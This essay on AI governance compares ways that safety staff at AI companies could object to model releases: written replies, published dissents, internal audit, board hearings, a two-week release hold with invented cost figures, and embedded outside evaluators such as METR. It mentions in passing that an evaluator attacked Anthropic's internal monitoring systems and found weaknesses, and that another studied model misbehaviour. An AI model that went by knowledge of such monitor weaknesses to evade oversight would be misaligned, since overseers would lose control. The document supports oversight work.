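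At a minimum, dissenters could ask for a written answer, with reasons, by a fixed date. The State Department has promised its diplomats a substantive reply since the 1970s. Suppose a tester complains that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are weak, and leadership replies that two other tests covered the gap. The tester can check whether they did, and leadership's reasons are on record and may look foolish later.

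Leadership could make a dissenter's right to a reply meaningless by sending a form letter or by replying after the release. To prevent that, the company would have to promise that no release goes ahead until she has a reply that addresses her evidence. Without that promise she can't delay a release, and even with it no outsider sees the exchange.

An AI company could let safety staff who oppose a release attach a page of dissent to the model's public safety report, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If the model later caused harm, everyone could see that leadership had known of the objection. The US Federal Reserve does something similar when it announces a decision on interest rates, naming the officials who voted against it and stating what they preferred.

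METR already does something similar from outside. In May, METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated version and a list of the differences. It promised a further update if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected its opinion, so Anthropic could not quietly rewrite the report after a favourable review. An employee writing a dissent would know more than METR but would depend on the company for her job. Leadership could choose who may write one, or remove the important parts as confidential. It could also require a dissent for every release, and readers would soon ignore them, much as people in Nemeth's experiments discounted an assigned devil's advocate.

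The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants companies to publish statistics on their internal channels. Its *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0 a company says it has a whistleblowing policy, at Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the policy works. That evidence could include the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of people who left after reporting. AIWI put only OpenAI at Level 1 and no AI company at Level 2, but its ratings seem to predate Anthropic's publication of its policy on RSP breaches.

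Some companies already publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. But a company could keep its count low by classifying complaints as questions or by making staff afraid to complain. AIWI's interviews suggest that some AI employees already suspect a report would be useless or even a trap. A published survey of whether staff trust the reporting channel would help outsiders interpret a low count.

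### Ways to reach the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies need internal auditors because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. In the usual model of corporate control, the staff who do the work manage its risks, specialist risk teams oversee them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. This gives the board its own source of information.

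An auditor might pick ten past releases and check whether each required test was run, who approved the release, and whether objections reached the person deciding. She would find a skipped cyberattack test even if every tester had been too afraid to mention it. The other internal rights discussed here don't help dissenters who stay silent.

Schuett warned that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors skilled enough to recognise bad practice. A chief executive who sets the auditor's pay and budget can easily capture her, so the board should control both. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds a choice between the company's own auditors, who can keep secrets more easily, and outside ones, who are more independent. An annual audit would be of little use to a company that releases a new model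 every few weeks. An auditor can establish that a company followed its rules, but not that the rules accept too much risk.

Staff could also have a right to put their case to the board in person. Under British company law, shareholders with 5% of the votes can require the directors to call a general meeting. If 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees could similarly demand a board hearing, they would need 265 signatures. A safety team of 40 could not collect those without discussing a secret AI model with more than 200 colleagues. A better threshold might be a fifth of the people already allowed to see the model's test results.

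An independent person would have to count the names, so that executives did not learn who had signed. Leadership could still restrict access to the test results until hardly anyone qualified to sign, or schedule the hearing for the day after the release. The board might also hold the hearing and do nothing.

Elected staff directors would have a right to be heard. In 2018 the US senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that employees elect at least 40% of the directors of American companies with revenue above $1bn. On a board of seven, that would be three directors, who would need one more vote to win. They would see the board's papers, and the chief executive couldn't remove them. But German worker directors seem to have influenced their companies by bargaining rather than by winning votes, and safety staff might not win an election against colleagues whose shares would gain from a faster release.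 Reserving one seat for a director elected by the safety staff would solve that problem, but it would give a few dozen people a privilege that thousands of their colleagues lack. Leadership could also weaken any staff director by settling important matters before the board meets.

### A two-week hold

Some industries let people stop work without first having to persuade anyone. American offshore drilling rules adopted in 2013 gave every worker the authority to stop a task that posed an imminent danger. Similarly, Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently.

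An AI company could combine the two ideas. Suppose it has five safety reviewers with fixed terms, and any three of them can postpone a release for up to two weeks. They must write down the flaw they suspect and a test that would show whether the model has it. The chief executive can end the hold early only if the model passes the test, and the release goes ahead after two weeks unless the board extends the hold.

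Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research is different because it applies automatically. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) mentions an exception for safety work, but no way for staff worried about a particular model to extend the wait.

The value of a hold depends on how often the reviewers are right. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 200 releases, 10 of which have a serious flaw. The reviewers object to six of the flawed releases (60%) and 19 of the 190 sound ones (10%). Six of their 25 objections (24%) are therefore correct.

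This record is better than it sounds, because a release the reviewers object to is about ten times as likely to have a serious flaw as one they let pass. Only four of the 175 releases they let pass have one.

Now suppose that each hold costs the company $20m and gives testers an even chance of finding and fixing a flaw that is really there. If H is the harm that a flawed release would do, a hold is worth its cost when

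0.24 × 0.5 × H > $20m

so H has to be more than about $167m. Over all 25 holds, which would fix three flawed releases on average, the sums are as follows.

| Harm from each flawed release (invented) | Cost of 25 holds | Harm prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $500m | $150m | $350m worse off |
| $167m | $500m | $500m | about even |
| $500m | $500m | $1.5bn | $1bn better off |

A hold is therefore better suited to dangerous flaws than to merely embarrassing ones. It also stops being worthwhile if delay is very expensive. If two weeks' delay let a rival take customers worth $200m, a flaw would have to do about $1.7bn of harm to justify the hold.

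These sums include everyone's losses, but a chief executive may consider only the company's. Suppose a flawed release would do $500m of harm, of which the company would bear $100m. Holding the release would cost the company $20m and save it an average of $12m, so leadership would refuse, even though the average saving across everyone, including the company, would be $60m. This is the best reason to give dissenters a right to a hold instead of relying on leadership to grant one.

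The reviewers might object more often if their objections had this much force. If they held 40% of sound releases instead of 10%, they would be right only 7% of the time, and a hold would no longer be worth $20m even for the $500m flaw. A company could limit the holds, perhaps to two a year. It could also make false alarms cheaper by ending each hold as soon as the model passes the test. If sound models passed in a quarter of the full hold time, the 25 holds would cost $215m instead of $500m.

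Leadership could get round the hold by calling a release a "preview", or by using the model only inside the company. It could also give the reviewers too little computing power to run their test and wait for the two weeks to pass. When nobody objects to a flawed release, as happens with four of the ten in the example, the company could defend it by pointing out that its safety reviewers had the power to stop it and chose not to.

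### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In a September essay, Dario Amodei argued for outside evaluators by pointing to a weakness in Anthropic's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked this out as the essay's most important passage. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators station inside banks. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had already called for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading companies.

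Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators but still had to negotiate the details. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

Anthropic now has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, study narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. If Anthropic makes METR remove something from a report, METR may tell the public whether it thought the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). By early November, METR had published reviews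 of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR's team of six can't watch everything at a company with thousands of staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners, but he still preferred having six people to having none.

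Needing a company's money or goodwill can also compromise evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Several evaluators have published a letter opposing such arrangements. METR depends less on these fees because it raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August, but it needs companies to give it access. In an earlier pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let companies withdraw without anyone finding out. METR wrote that its need for good relationships influenced that choice and made it slower to contest redactions.

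OpenAI's November agreements are much narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. METR is studying misbehaviour in one large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

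These evaluators can't stop a release, but they can help an internal minority by repeating an employee's warning, with evidence, to people her managers don't control. She first has to be able to talk to them safely, and METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff. A frightened tester at OpenAI would gain little from Apollo, because Apollo may have to involve the company before they can talk.

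Evaluators also work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very hard to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. An evaluator may therefore find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, and the company can advertise the result.

No single right passes all five tests, even if the company introduces it in good faith.

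| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Only if the release must wait for it | What the job provides | No | Whoever must reply | None |
| Published dissent | No | What the job provides | No, though a dismissal would look bad | The public | The opinion itself |
| Published statistics | No | No | No, but may expose retaliation | No | Yearly figures |
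| Internal auditor | No | Yes, with full access | If the board controls her job | Board | None unless the board publishes |
| Hearing forced by staff | Only if the release must wait for it | What signatories know | If nobody reveals the names | Board | None |
| Elected staff directors | By winning over other directors | Board papers | Yes, as directors | They sit on the board | Listed US companies must disclose resignations over disagreements |
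| Two-week hold | Yes, for two weeks | Test results | With fixed terms | Board, which can extend it | If the company publishes each hold |
| Embedded evaluators (METR at Anthropic) | No | Broad, but not the model's design | Access is voluntary | Leadership and the public | Its own reports |

A hold and a team of evaluators would complement each other. Reviewers with good information from the evaluators would raise fewer false alarms, and the evaluators could tell the public how leadership had responded to a hold.

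### Leaks, pretexts and accountability

Every right that gives more people access to the facts also increases the number of people who could leak them. Outside evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they saw nothing sensitive. Making evaluators work on company computers reduces this risk. Anthropic's refusal to show METR the design of its models reduces it further, but nobody has found a way to keep a design completely secret and also let outsiders judge whether it is dangerous.

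Delaying a model can lose sales, and it may also delay medical research or the repair of a dangerous earlier model. A sensible hold would exempt repairs, as Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety work. The effect on competition is harder to avoid. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But at the rate in the invented example, a company that made eight releases a year would face about one hold a year, lasting at most two weeks.

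A faction could also use safety as a pretext. Reviewers who opposed a military contract might hold an unrelated model until leadership dropped the contract, or managers might encourage a hold on a rival team's product. Requiring reviewers to justify a hold with a written claim that a test can settle would stop the crudest abuses. It would also exclude some honest concerns, such as the fear that a new design will make future models harder to monitor, which no two-week test could settle.

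Publishing the reviewers' record would help less than one might expect. Honest reviewers who are right 24% of the time still have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong five times in a row, so it could take years to distinguish them from a faction.

The most serious objection is about accountability. Shareholders can sue directors and, at most companies, replace them, but three safety reviewers who blocked a valuable model would answer to nobody. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plans for regulation, saying that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

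A hold that expires after two weeks largely answers this objection because the board still makes the final decision, whereas a permanent veto would let a few employees make decisions for which other people are responsible. The objection is weaker at a company like Meta, where the directors can hardly hold Mark Zuckerberg to account either.

A government regulator would be better suited to hold a permanent veto. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei's second essay suggested the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. If Congress created such a regulator, which it has not done, staff would need only enough power to hold a model until the regulator had examined it.

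### Do weak rights lead to stronger ones?

METR's history is the best evidence that limited rights of access can grow. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the organisation never meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight. In 2025 it reviewed one Anthropic report on sabotage. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, and by October METR had six people in the building. Each job gave Anthropic some reason to trust METR with the next. But the biggest step came after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so those events, rather than METR's earlier work, may have prompted it.

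The State Department's Dissent Channel is evidence on the other side. It has existed for more than half a century, and its users still can't delay a policy.

Voluntary promises can also take the place of law. NPR reported that the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. Amodei instead wants Congress to require every leading company to admit evaluators. Anthropic's experience with METR could support either position, since it shows that the arrangement is practical and that a company will adopt it without a law.

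Weak rights seem more likely to lead to stronger ones when they produce evidence that outsiders can see. If a company discloses that it received 40 reports of weak safeguards and changed nothing, its staff, a journalist or a senator can use those figures to demand stronger rights. If it hears the same complaints in private, the people who made them may feel better, but nobody else will know about them. Staff who can win only a weak right should therefore generally prefer published statistics or a published dissent to another meeting.

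They should also ask for a date by which the company must review the right. OpenAI's agreements include something similar. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce would then see more models and learn how test results affect release decisions.
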